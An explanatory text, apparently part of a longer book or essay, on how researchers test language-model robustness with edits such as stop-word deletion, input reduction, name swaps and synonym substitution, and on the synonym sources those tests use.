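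Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, suggest a mechanism. They trained a copy of a language model to reconstruct the preceding text from the model's internal representation of a single token. This worked best from articles, similar small words and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns. The researchers infer that models use these tokens to store context. If so, deleting "the" could harm a model's performance even where a human reader would not miss the word. The experiment shows that the information is present at these tokens, but not that the model relies on it.

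However, the judge's verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge saw each shortened question beside the original, while the models received only the shortened version. Anyone who has just read "from Boston to Denver" will easily understand "Boston Denver". The high average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and edited questions is not conclusive either, because sentence embeddings often miss the relations that stop words express.

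The human checks raise further doubt. Three experts labelled 35 edits for each combination of benchmark and edit type, and their labels agreed with the judge's in 94.0% of cases. Romanou and colleagues do not report how many edits the experts flagged. But if the judge flagged about one in 500 edits in this sample, as it did overall, then nearly all the disagreements must be edits that an expert flagged and the judge passed, which would mean the experts flagged about 6%. This estimate is inferred from a summary figure and covers all four kinds of edit, but a rate of that size could account for much of the loss from deletion.

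The differences between models also suggest that removing stop words loses information. Extra spaces lowered Qwen-32b's score by only 1.47 points and paraphrase by 0.45, so the model does not seem especially sensitive to form. Removing stop words still lowered its score by 5.05 points.

Removing stop words selectively reduces the loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it. Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove stop words and punctuation only where this would not alter the meaning. They tested four small models on MMLU, one of the benchmarks in *Brittlebench*. Average accuracy was 40.3% on the original questions, 34.1% when a program removed all stop words and punctuation, and 38.0% after GPT-4o's selective removal. On a second benchmark, in which the relevant facts are scattered through long texts, two of the four models did no better with selective removal than with full removal.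 Razzhigaev and colleagues take the remaining losses as evidence that models depend on these words and punctuation. Some of the losses may also come from deletions that changed the meaning because GPT-4o misjudged them. GPT-4o presumably removed fewer words than the program did, which would reduce the losses under either explanation.

Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by model. A direct test would be to have people answer the shortened questions without seeing the originals. If they scored as well on these as on the full questions, the problem would be in the models.

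### Step-by-step reasoning and code

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy overall but did little to protect it against typing errors, stop-word deletion and extra spaces. Reasoning might have helped the model reconstruct the question if it merely had trouble with the unfamiliar form. The edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it, so the loss shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. (The starting accuracies are higher than in the table because this analysis left out questions for which a program could not extract an answer.) The edits also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, according to another language-model judge.

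The largest drops were on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs from a description. Under word-level edits, the success rate of Qwen-32B fell from 37.20% to 0.92% and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 47.56% to 1.83%. These figures pool all the word-level edits, so they don't isolate the effect of stop words. The programs no longer ran because the models copied the damage from the prompt into them, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, not because the models misunderstood the task. On GSM8K, where a stray space does not invalidate the answer, the same edits lowered Qwen-32B's score by 14.88 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 3.22.

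### When the answer outlives the question

So far, the evidence of trouble has been a fall in accuracy. But stable accuracy does not mean that the deleted words were unnecessary. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows why.

Their method, input reduction, removes words from a text while making sure that the model's answer stays the same. Let y be the model's original answer and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives it for the text x. The importance of the word xᵢ is the drop in this probability when the word is missing:

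importance(xᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without xᵢ)

The program deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats until another deletion would change the model's answer. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the gradient, much as *HotFlip* does for swaps. They also explored several deletion sequences at once to find the shortest text that would still produce the same answer.

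Input reduction can remove a question's keywords and leave only a stop word, without changing the model's answer. In one example, a model had to find the answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. It correctly chose his Colorado Springs experiments, with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", which is on most stop lists, and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

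Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The shortened questions or statements averaged 2.27, 2.30 and 1.50 words, respectively. The model's accuracy stayed the same because the method only allows cuts that leave the model's answer unchanged. But people's F1 score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.58% to 31.72%, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. In the third task, people's accuracy hardly changed where the correct answer was that the second statement neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, which makes sense because a fragment rarely contains enough information to show either.

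Deleting a single word can make a question unanswerable. Another question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave different places for the two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". After that, no reader could know which team the question was about, but the model kept giving the same answer with the same high confidence. In terms of the three conditions for an adversarial example, the model's answer is constant while the correct answer O(x′) no longer exists. This is an extreme form of what Jia and Liang call overstability.

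Feng and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high confidence to the right answer on complete questions, but never trains it to give low confidence on fragments. They therefore trained the models further to spread their probability over many answers when given a shortened text. Accuracy on normal questions barely changed, and the shortened paragraph questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average. The question about Tesla was now shortened only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 score on such questions rose to 51.61%, still far below their score on complete ones.

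Input reduction searches for words that can be deleted without changing a model's answer, while a stop list removes the same words every time. Results from input reduction therefore don't show how often ordinary deletion leaves a model with an unjustified answer. They do show that an unchanged answer is not evidence of unchanged meaning, and the same is true when researchers delete tokens from program code. Claude Opus 4.5 still answers 74% of questions correctly without stop words, but some of those questions may also have become unanswerable, and the model may have guessed correctly from the answer options or the remaining keywords.

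Later research also found that some edits affected models much more than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) reported that even small changes to characters and words could lower the performance of BERT and similar models. Other studies found that such models often kept their answers when the words of a sentence were shuffled. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of this contrast to how many pairs of adjacent letters each edit preserves. Across about fifty ways of scrambling text, performance rose with the share of pairs preserved. Shuffling whole words preserves most of these pairs, whereas scrambling letters destroys them. Word order mattered less, even though it determines who did what to whom.

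Input reduction became a tool for inspecting models. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used it to see which words a sentiment classifier relied on, but noted that the method requires meaningful confidence values on texts unlike those seen in training. Feng and colleagues had found that confidence values on such texts were not meaningful.

Much of a prompt can also be deleted without changing the content of a large language model's output. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that contained worked examples for as long as that content stayed the same, and removed 65.3% of the characters on average. For the two largest models, the figures were 79% and 86%, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that such prompts are very redundant, which is likely, since several worked examples often demonstrate the same thing. But its criterion is again an unchanged output,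 so some of the deleted text may have mattered to a human reader.

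## When names can be swapped

A person's name often matters less to an answer than "not" or "from" does. Take the problem "Mary had five apples and gave two to Tom. How many does Mary have left?" If Mary becomes Anna throughout, the answer is still three, because the name only distinguishes her from Tom and almost any other name would work as well. Researchers can therefore produce many versions of a question by swapping names, and they know the correct answer to each in advance.

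A name swap is usually label-preserving but not meaning-preserving, because a sentence about Anna makes a claim about a different person. If the answer itself contains the name, the correct answer has to change as well. "Who gave away two apples?" has the answer "Mary" before the swap and "Anna" after it. If r stands for the renaming and O for the correct answer, a safe swap satisfies

O(r(x)) = r(O(x)).

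Renaming doesn't change a number or a label such as "positive", so in those cases the equation just means that the correct answer stays the same.

### Five conditions for a safe swap

Each of these examples breaks one of the conditions:

1. Every mention of the name changes. "Anna had five apples and gave two to Tom. How many does Mary have left?" has no answer.
2. The pronouns still agree. In "Mary told Tom that she had won", Mary is the winner. In "John told Tom that she had won", the winner is some woman outside the sentence.
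3. The new name does not already occur in the text. Changing Mary to Tom produces "Tom had five apples and gave two to Tom."
4. The new name refers to the same type of thing. "Washington" can mean a person, a city or the United States government. A program that takes it for a surname may turn "Washington imposed new tariffs" into "Jefferson imposed new tariffs".
5. No fact about the bearer affects the answer. "Was Einstein born before 1900?" has the answer yes, but the same question about Beyoncé has the answer no.

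A simple text search shows whether a new name already occurs in the text. Finding every mention of the old name is harder, because the same woman may appear as "Elizabeth", "Liz" and "Mrs Bennet". In code, fixed rules determine which mentions refer to the same variable. A program has to interpret the context to tell whether "Washington" is a person or a place. Deciding whether a fact about a named person matters requires knowledge of both the person and the task.

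### Invariance tests in CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020) included name swaps in CheckList, a method for testing language models much as engineers test software. They use the term "invariance test" for a robustness test with a label-preserving edit. No one has to label the texts first, because the test only compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

They tried this on tweets to airlines, using three commercial services that classify sentiment and two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. They counted a failure when the predicted sentiment changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The table shows the percentage of failures in late 2019.

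| Model | Person's name changed | Place name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Google | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Amazon | 9.1 | 14.8 |
| BERT | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 | 6.4 |

Swapping place names caused more failures in every model. Some of those swaps changed more than the place. In one, a customer wanted the airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, and the test replaced Cuba with Canada. The new wish makes no sense, because airlines already flew to Canada, but its tone is the same, so the expected label still holds.

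Ribeiro and colleagues also tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa that decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. When they changed a name in both questions, the right answer stayed the same, but BERT changed its answer in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. When they changed the name in only one question, the two no longer matched, as when one asked what India thinks of Donald Trump and the other what India thinks of John Green. BERT failed to distinguish such pairs in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%.

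A model that ignored names would pass every test in which both names change, but it would treat the questions about Trump and Green as duplicates. A good model has to keep track of which name is which without its answer depending on the particular names, and invariance tests alone can't show that it does this.

### Names of public figures

A model's training text may contain a lot about a public figure, much of it hostile. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, measured how strongly such names affect toxicity and sentiment scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, their toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69.

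They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit and a fitness forum. Each comment contained a third-person singular pronoun such as "he" or "her", which a program replaced with the names of controversial people, one at a time. Write xₙ for the comment x with the name n in it and f for the model's score. For each comment they calculated

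range(x) = highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ).

The average range across names was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. The sentiment scale runs from −1 to 1, so it is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, but the effect on sentiment is larger even after allowing for this. Ranges depend on the two most extreme names, so they are larger than the effect of a typical name. The average standard deviation was only about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment.

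Even a small shift in score can matter if a website removes every comment above some threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared A, the set of comments above the threshold before a swap, with B, the set above it afterwards:

distance = 1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both).

Suppose ten comments count as toxic before the swap and ten after it, with eight in both sets. Twelve comments appear in at least one set, so the distance is 1 − 8/12 ≈ 0.33, although only two of the original ten have lost their label. The measured distances ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this as a rough sign that 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change their label. The true share may be lower, as it is in the example.

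Not all of these changes are errors. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores, because facts about the two men matter. They argue that a trend across a collection of comments is still a sign of bias, which is reasonable because few comments compare anyone to a historical figure.

Pronouns raise another difficulty, because they usually refer to someone the comment has already mentioned. "My brother called and he was rude" can become "My brother called and Taylor Swift was rude", which brings in a new person. This weakens the result for labels, which compares the altered comments with the originals. The score ranges are better evidence, because they compare two altered comments that differ only in the name.

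### First names with a famous bearer

Even a common first name can evoke a particular person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave language models the beginning of a text and looked at the most probable next word. GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8% after "Donald" alone, 99.0% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald".

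The effect depends on the training text. Given only the first name of each public figure on a list of people in the news, GPT2-XL, which was trained on web pages, most often continued with that person's surname for 50.7% of the list. For an older model trained on fiction, the surname was never the most frequent continuation.

Shwartz and colleagues also had the models continue phrases like "Donald is a" for many names, then trained classifiers to identify the name from the continuation alone. For GPT2-XL, the F1 score averaged 0.55 across all names but reached 0.92 for Donald. Virginia and Irma were also easy to identify, supposedly because Virginia is a state and Irma was a hurricane. So even a list of only first names may contain some that a model treats as something other than a person's name.

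To see whether this affects answers, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 question templates with slots for two people, filled them with names of the same gender, and exchanged the two names. If Emily lent Hillary a book, the lender is Emily before the exchange and Hillary after it. The design is careful because the pronouns still agree and no new name enters the text. They counted how often the exchange changed the role the model picked, for instance from the lender to the borrower.

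Swapping the names changed the answers of five models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in 7.3% to 15.7% of cases. For RoBERTa-large, the rate was 9.8% overall but 34.6% for pairs that included the name Hillary. Two models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, changed their choice in only 2.5% and 0.2% of cases. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that these models learned to ignore associations with famous people because the puzzles contain many generic names.

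### Names in maths problems

School maths problems suit name swaps because their characters are invented. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with variable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

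In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names of people, places, foods and currencies. The models' accuracy on the original problems was fairly close to the middle of their results on the renamed ones. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more and made it vary more from set to set. The researchers still found it "both striking and concerning" that accuracy varied at all when only names changed, because they would not expect this of a pupil who understood the mathematics.

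Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) object, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, that any model which sometimes makes mistakes will score differently on different sets. If a model solves each problem independently with probability p, its percentage scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of

100 × √(p(1 − p) / 100).

Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, solved 79.1% of the problems on average when both names and numbers changed. Its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 points the formula gives for chance alone.

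In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong standard. Whether a solver gets a problem right should depend on whether it understands the problem, whatever names are used, so its total score should hardly vary. They report that Gemma2-9B failed some problems it had solved in their original form, even when only the names had changed.

Both sides are partly right, and the figures for Gemma2-9B allow a rough estimate of how consistent it was. The square of the standard deviation would be 0 for a perfectly consistent solver and about 16.5 for one that relied on chance. It was about 8.9, or 54% of the chance value. If the versions in each set were drawn independently, about half of the variation in the model's answers came from differences between versions of the same problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found a similar share for most open-weight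 models. The estimate covers changes to names and numbers together, so the share for names alone is probably smaller.

The lower average accuracy on the new problems is a separate issue, and much of the criticism concerns the numbers used in them. Ivanova and colleagues point out that one original problem had 62 toys, while its template only allowed totals between 100 and 500. Larger numbers make arithmetic mistakes more likely. They found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the original and new problems for only four of the 25 models, and one of those four did better on the new ones.

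Two of these four results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, look unreliable. *GSM-Symbolic* lists exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new problems for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they solved 50% and 33% of the original problems. The same is true of Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version, which solved 61% and 74%. Separate tests are unlikely to match exactly, so the paper probably lists one model's result for both models in each pair.

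In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the tests on 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. They found a significant change in eight models, but in four of those the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers. Differences in number size do not affect the name-only experiment, because the numbers stayed the same.

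There is less evidence about newer models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the problems with new names and numbers, but it does not separate the two kinds of change. It deals mainly with another claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that adding an irrelevant clause sharply lowers accuracy. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of 945 such clauses as truly irrelevant. With those 117, accuracy fell by at most about two points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. The supposed failures therefore came largely from clauses that might reasonably have changed the answer.

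GPT-4o already scored 94.9% on the new problems in 2024, compared with 95% on the originals. A strong model is therefore unlikely to lose much accuracy on school maths when only the names change.

### Why bias audits swap names

Bias auditors also swap names, but they choose the names for what they signal, usually gender or ethnicity. The best-known example is a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). As *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, they sent out identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names, and those with White-sounding names received more calls from employers.

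In some audits the text itself contains the correct answer, so a wrong answer is clearly an error. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the names were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%.

A résumé does not determine whether an employer should invite the applicant. Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" changes what many readers will infer about the applicant, but the auditor claims that employers should disregard the change. This normative claim does not imply that the two résumés mean the same thing. O(x) therefore has to stand for the answer that people ought to give rather than the one they actually give, because the employers in the field experiment treated the names differently. Asking more people to label the résumés would not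 show whether the swap is valid, since they might share the employers' bias.

Whether swapping names should change the result also depends on the task. Changing Mary to John should not affect a loan decision, but it may properly affect a diagnosis of abdominal pain, because some causes occur only in women.

The rest of the text must still fit the new name. A résumé that mentions the women's hockey team gives conflicting signals about gender if the name is changed to John. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that, in résumés without names, models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. An audit that changes only the name may therefore underestimate how strongly a model responds to gender or ethnicity.

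Audits of language models have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which Black women received the least favourable advice and another in which hiring recommendations favoured White women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded names.

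How auditors ask for a decision may explain some of the disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also describes a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which Vohra and Ravikiran registered their comparisons in advance. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking changed the results about as much as swapping the names did.

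Names can also affect a model's output without consistently favouring one group. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of résumés with different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly with the name, mainly in the most extreme cases. In a simulation where a language model judged the applicants, these differences made hiring decisions less stable without favouring any one group. An audit that compares group averages could miss this instability, but an invariance test would count every decision that changed.

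## Where the synonyms come from

Almost any name can replace another in a school maths problem, but most other words need a replacement that means the same thing. The words a program may substitute for a given word are that word's candidate set. Some programs look candidates up in a database that people compiled, and others calculate them from large amounts of text.

*Can NMT Understand Me?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a synonym can go wrong. A programmer writes "clear the contents of the register". A register is a small storage place inside a processor, and clearing it normally means setting all its bits to 0. "Empty the contents of the register" is an acceptable rewording. "Purify the contents of the register" doesn't fit, because programmers don't use the word. "Shift the contents of the register" is a normal instruction, but it moves the bits left or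 right. If the register holds 0110, clearing it gives 0000 and shifting it one place left gives 1100.

Liguori and colleagues found "shift" among the synonyms of "clear" in Oxford's online dictionary, probably under the sense of getting rid of something, as in shifting a stain. A filter that checks only the part of speech would accept all three replacements, since they are all verbs. The researchers also considered restricting candidates to words from programming books and tutorials, but thought that compiling such a dictionary might take too long or be unfeasible. That dictionary would have excluded "purify" but not "shift".

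### WordNet

WordNet is a database of English that groups words into synonym sets, one for each meaning. Version 3.0 has 155,287 different words and phrases in 117,659 sets, according to ManKier's *wnstats*, a copy of the database's manual page. A word with several senses belongs to several sets, so the sets have 206,941 entries in total, or about 1.8 each. A large share of the sets must therefore contain only one word and offer no substitute.

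The verb "clear" has 24 senses in Open English Wordnet, a newer version of the database. The one that applies to a register is "rid of instructions or data", with the example "clear a memory buffer". "Clear" is the only word in that set, so a program that identifies the right sense finds no candidates. If the program instead ignores senses and collects the members of all 24 sets, it gets 35 other words and phrases, counting spelling variants. These include "unclutter", "authorize", "solve", "earn" and "acquit", which no programmer would use for clearing a register.

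Neither method produces "empty". WordNet also links each set of synonyms to a broader term, and HyperDic's *clear*, a web page that displays these links, gives "empty" as the broader term for the computing sense. Using the broader term works here but is risky in general. For clearing a desk, the broader term is "change", and changing a desk could mean replacing it. WordNet does avoid "purify", which Open English Wordnet groups with words like "distill", "purge" and "sanctify", but never with "clear".

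To pick the right set, a program has to work out which sense the sentence uses. WordNet makes this hard by dividing senses very finely. The entry *clear v* in the University of Colorado's verb dictionary merges 14 of the verb's senses into one group. Coarser groups make the choice easier, but they add more unsuitable words to the candidates.

### Paraphrase databases

The Paraphrase Database, or PPDB, depends much less on hand-written entries. Its compilers paired English expressions that correspond to the same foreign expression in translated texts. The German verb "löschen", for example, can mean "clear", "delete" or "erase" when the object is data, so translations into English suggest that the three are paraphrases. "Erase the contents of the register" would be a good result. But "löschen" also means "extinguish" when the object is a fire, so the same method can link "clear" to "extinguish".

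A program looks up the word and keeps the pairs with a high enough score in the database. Each entry pairs two expressions without specifying the sense, so the lookup returns the same pairs whether the word is used about data or about fires. Version 2.0 of the database does label how the two expressions are related, such as "Equivalence" for synonyms and "Exclusion" for words that rule each other out.

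Applying these labels strictly leaves few synonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, took only the single-word pairs marked "Equivalence" from the largest version of PPDB. This gave them 31,828 pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, less than one synonym per word on average.

### HowNet

HowNet describes word senses with sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports 2,187 of them. The word "apple" has four senses in HowNet (a computer, a phone, a fruit and a tree), each described by a small tree of sememes joined by labelled links.

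Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used these descriptions to find substitutes. Their program accepts a word if it is the same part of speech as the original and one of its senses has exactly the same sememes as one of the original's senses. The program doesn't check whether the matching sense is the one used in the sentence. Yang and colleagues, whose attack combines candidates from WordNet and HowNet, require only one sememe in common.

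On three collections of text, Zang and colleagues found an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word with HowNet and 3.1 to 3.6 with WordNet. Filtered word embeddings gave 3.3 to 3.4, but this partly reflects the filter's settings, since looser limits would let through more neighbours.

*Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* (2022) explains that the method assumes two senses with the same sememes have the same meaning. Two thousand sememes are too few for this to hold. In a sentence about a woman who breaks "the pie dish", WordNet had no synonym for "pie", while HowNet supplied more than sixty words, including "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn". Zang and colleagues count many of the HowNet words as appropriate. This is defensible for their task, which was to classify the sentence as positive or negative, because replacing "pie" with "ham" doesn't change the sentiment. But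 these substitutions preserve only the label, and they cast doubt on the researchers' claim that the sememe method avoids words that are related but not similar.

Whether "purify" counted as a synonym of "clear" would depend on how much detail the annotators had recorded. Clearing a register and purifying water both involve removing something. If the annotators had described both verbs only as "remove", the program would treat them as synonyms, but a further sememe for what is removed would distinguish them.

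### Why opposites end up close together

Word embeddings require no annotators, but as the example of "expensive" and "cheaper" showed, they often place opposites close together. Simple word counts are enough to produce this effect. Suppose that a collection of travel articles contains these counts, which are invented:

| Word | Times near "hotel" | Times near "ticket" | Times near "restaurant" |
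|---|---|---|---|
| expensive | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| cheap | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| pricey | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the counts serve as embeddings, the cosine similarity of "expensive" and "cheap" is 0.99, while that of "expensive" and "pricey" is only 0.88. Writers discuss whether hotels, tickets and restaurants are expensive or cheap, so both words appear near the same words. "Pricey" is rarer and, in this collection, more typical of restaurant reviews. Real training methods are more elaborate but rely on the same kind of evidence. In GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "east" are all compass directions, and "west" is the closest.

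A program can use embeddings to find candidate synonyms for a word by taking a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, or all the words within some distance. This finds candidates for nearly every word, but they may be opposites or only share a topic, like "father" and "mother" in an example from Liguori and colleagues.

Methods such as GloVe also give each word only one embedding. The embedding of "clear" has to cover clear skies, clear explanations and cleared registers, and since the adjective is very common, its neighbours probably include words like "obvious" and "unclear". When the word being replaced is the verb "clear", a part-of-speech filter would remove these adjectives, but not verbs such as "fill" or "load", which programmers also use with registers.

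### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues wanted a dialogue system to recognise that "pricey" restaurants are expensive without also offering the cheap ones. Their method, counter-fitting, takes finished embeddings and moves them according to lists of synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as

d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w),

so that d is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles. With a prime marking the new embeddings, the method adds up three kinds of penalty:

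- **Antonym repel:** max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)) for every pair of antonyms. The penalty disappears once the two are at least at right angles.
- **Synonym attract:** d(u′, w′) for every pair of synonyms. It disappears only when they point the same way.
- **Vector space preservation:** max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)) for pairs that were originally within a distance of 0.2. It discourages old neighbours from drifting apart, because the original embeddings contain useful information that the lists lack.

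The total is a weighted sum, k₁ × repel + k₂ × attract + k₃ × preservation, and Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. In the invented embeddings used earlier, "expensive" had a cosine similarity of 0.984 to "cheaper" and 0.960 to "costly". The penalty is 1 − 0.016 = 0.984 for the antonyms "expensive" and "cheaper", but only 0.040 for the synonyms "expensive" and "costly", so lowering the total mainly requires moving "cheaper" away from "expensive". A program does this by repeatedly adjusting the embeddings, and it took less than two minutes on a laptop.

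The synonyms came from PPDB and the antonyms from PPDB and WordNet. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the embeddings on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. They calculated the rank correlation between the human ranking and the embeddings' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Counter-fitting raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a set of embeddings already trained on paraphrases. By comparison, individual annotators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ranking.

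Pushing antonyms apart improved the word vectors more than pulling synonyms together. WordNet's antonyms alone raised GloVe's score to 0.52, while PPDB's synonyms alone raised it to 0.46. All of Paragram's gain came from WordNet's antonyms.

Counter-fitting fixed eight of the 17 worst errors in Paragram. Five of those pairs were on neither list, and were corrected because moving one word affects its neighbours. "Groom" and "bride" remained too close, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) criticises the method for moving each listed pair without considering its relation to all the other words, and proposes a successor that does.

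A better ranking of word pairs doesn't guarantee good substitutes. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" no longer include "cheaper", but they include "afford", which is a verb. The neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC".

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, nevertheless used counter-fitted GloVe embeddings "to ensure that the nearest neighbors are synonyms". For each word, their program takes up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5, ranks them with a language model by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keeps the best four. This ranking would probably remove "afford", because "an afford hotel" is ungrammatical, but it might keep "BBC" as a substitute for "British", because "a BBC film" is as fluent as "a British film".

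Counter-fitting doesn't separate senses either. Mrkšić and colleagues treated two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposites. HyperDic lists "convict" as an opposite of "clear" in the sense of clearing a suspect, so counter-fitting pushes the two words apart in every context. HyperDic lists no opposite for the computing sense of "clear". Open English Wordnet lists "fill" as an antonym of "empty", but not of "clear". WordNet's antonyms therefore don't directly push "fill" away from "clear", although filling a register is nearly the reverse of clearing it.

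### Filling a blank

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. To get candidate replacements, a program hides the original word and takes the model's most probable predictions. These predictions depend on the whole sentence, so they are unlikely to include "acquit" or "purify" before "the contents of the register".

However, a word that fits the sentence need not mean the same as the original. Yang and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" are equally fluent at the end of "the food was". In the register example, "read", "copy", "save" and "shift" would all fit, but each is a different operation. The surrounding words show that the missing word is a verb for an operation on a register's contents, but not which one. If a program leaves the original word visible to the model instead of hiding it, the model is more likely to predict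 related words, but these include opposites.

Masked models can also help choose a word's sense. *Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* describes a program that takes the words HowNet lists as equivalent to each sense and uses a masked model to score how well they fit the sentence. It then chooses the sense whose words have the highest average score. The same method would work with WordNet for many words, but not for the computing sense of "clear", for which WordNet lists no synonyms.

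The table compares the six sources.

| Source | Coverage | Separates word senses | Uses the sentence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Many words, but often no synonym | Yes, very finely | No | Synonym of the wrong sense ("acquit") |
| PPDB | Words and phrases; few pairs if the program keeps only "Equivalence" | No | No | Expressions that share only one translation ("extinguish") |
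| HowNet | Many words, with 11 to 14 substitutes each on average | Yes | No | Other members of the same category ("ham" for "pie") |
| Plain embeddings | Nearly every word | No | No | Opposites ("west" for "east") |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Nearly every word | No | No | Related words ("BBC" for "British") and unlisted opposites |
| Masked language model | Any position in a sentence | Indirectly, through the context | Yes | Words that fit but mean something else ("bad" for "good") |

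Programs can combine sources in two ways. Yang and colleagues pool the candidates from WordNet and HowNet, which gives the attack more choice but includes the errors of both. Alzantot and colleagues require a candidate to pass both an embedding test and a language-model test, which removes some errors but also some good synonyms.

### Why exact synonyms are rare

Even a perfect database would contain few usable substitutes, because words that share a meaning usually differ in how people use them, for example in formality. WordNet lists "assoil" as a synonym of "acquit", but a news report that a jury had assoiled a banker would puzzle most readers. One of Alzantot and colleagues' altered film reviews replaces "kids" with "youngsters", which refers to the same people but sounds older and stiffer.

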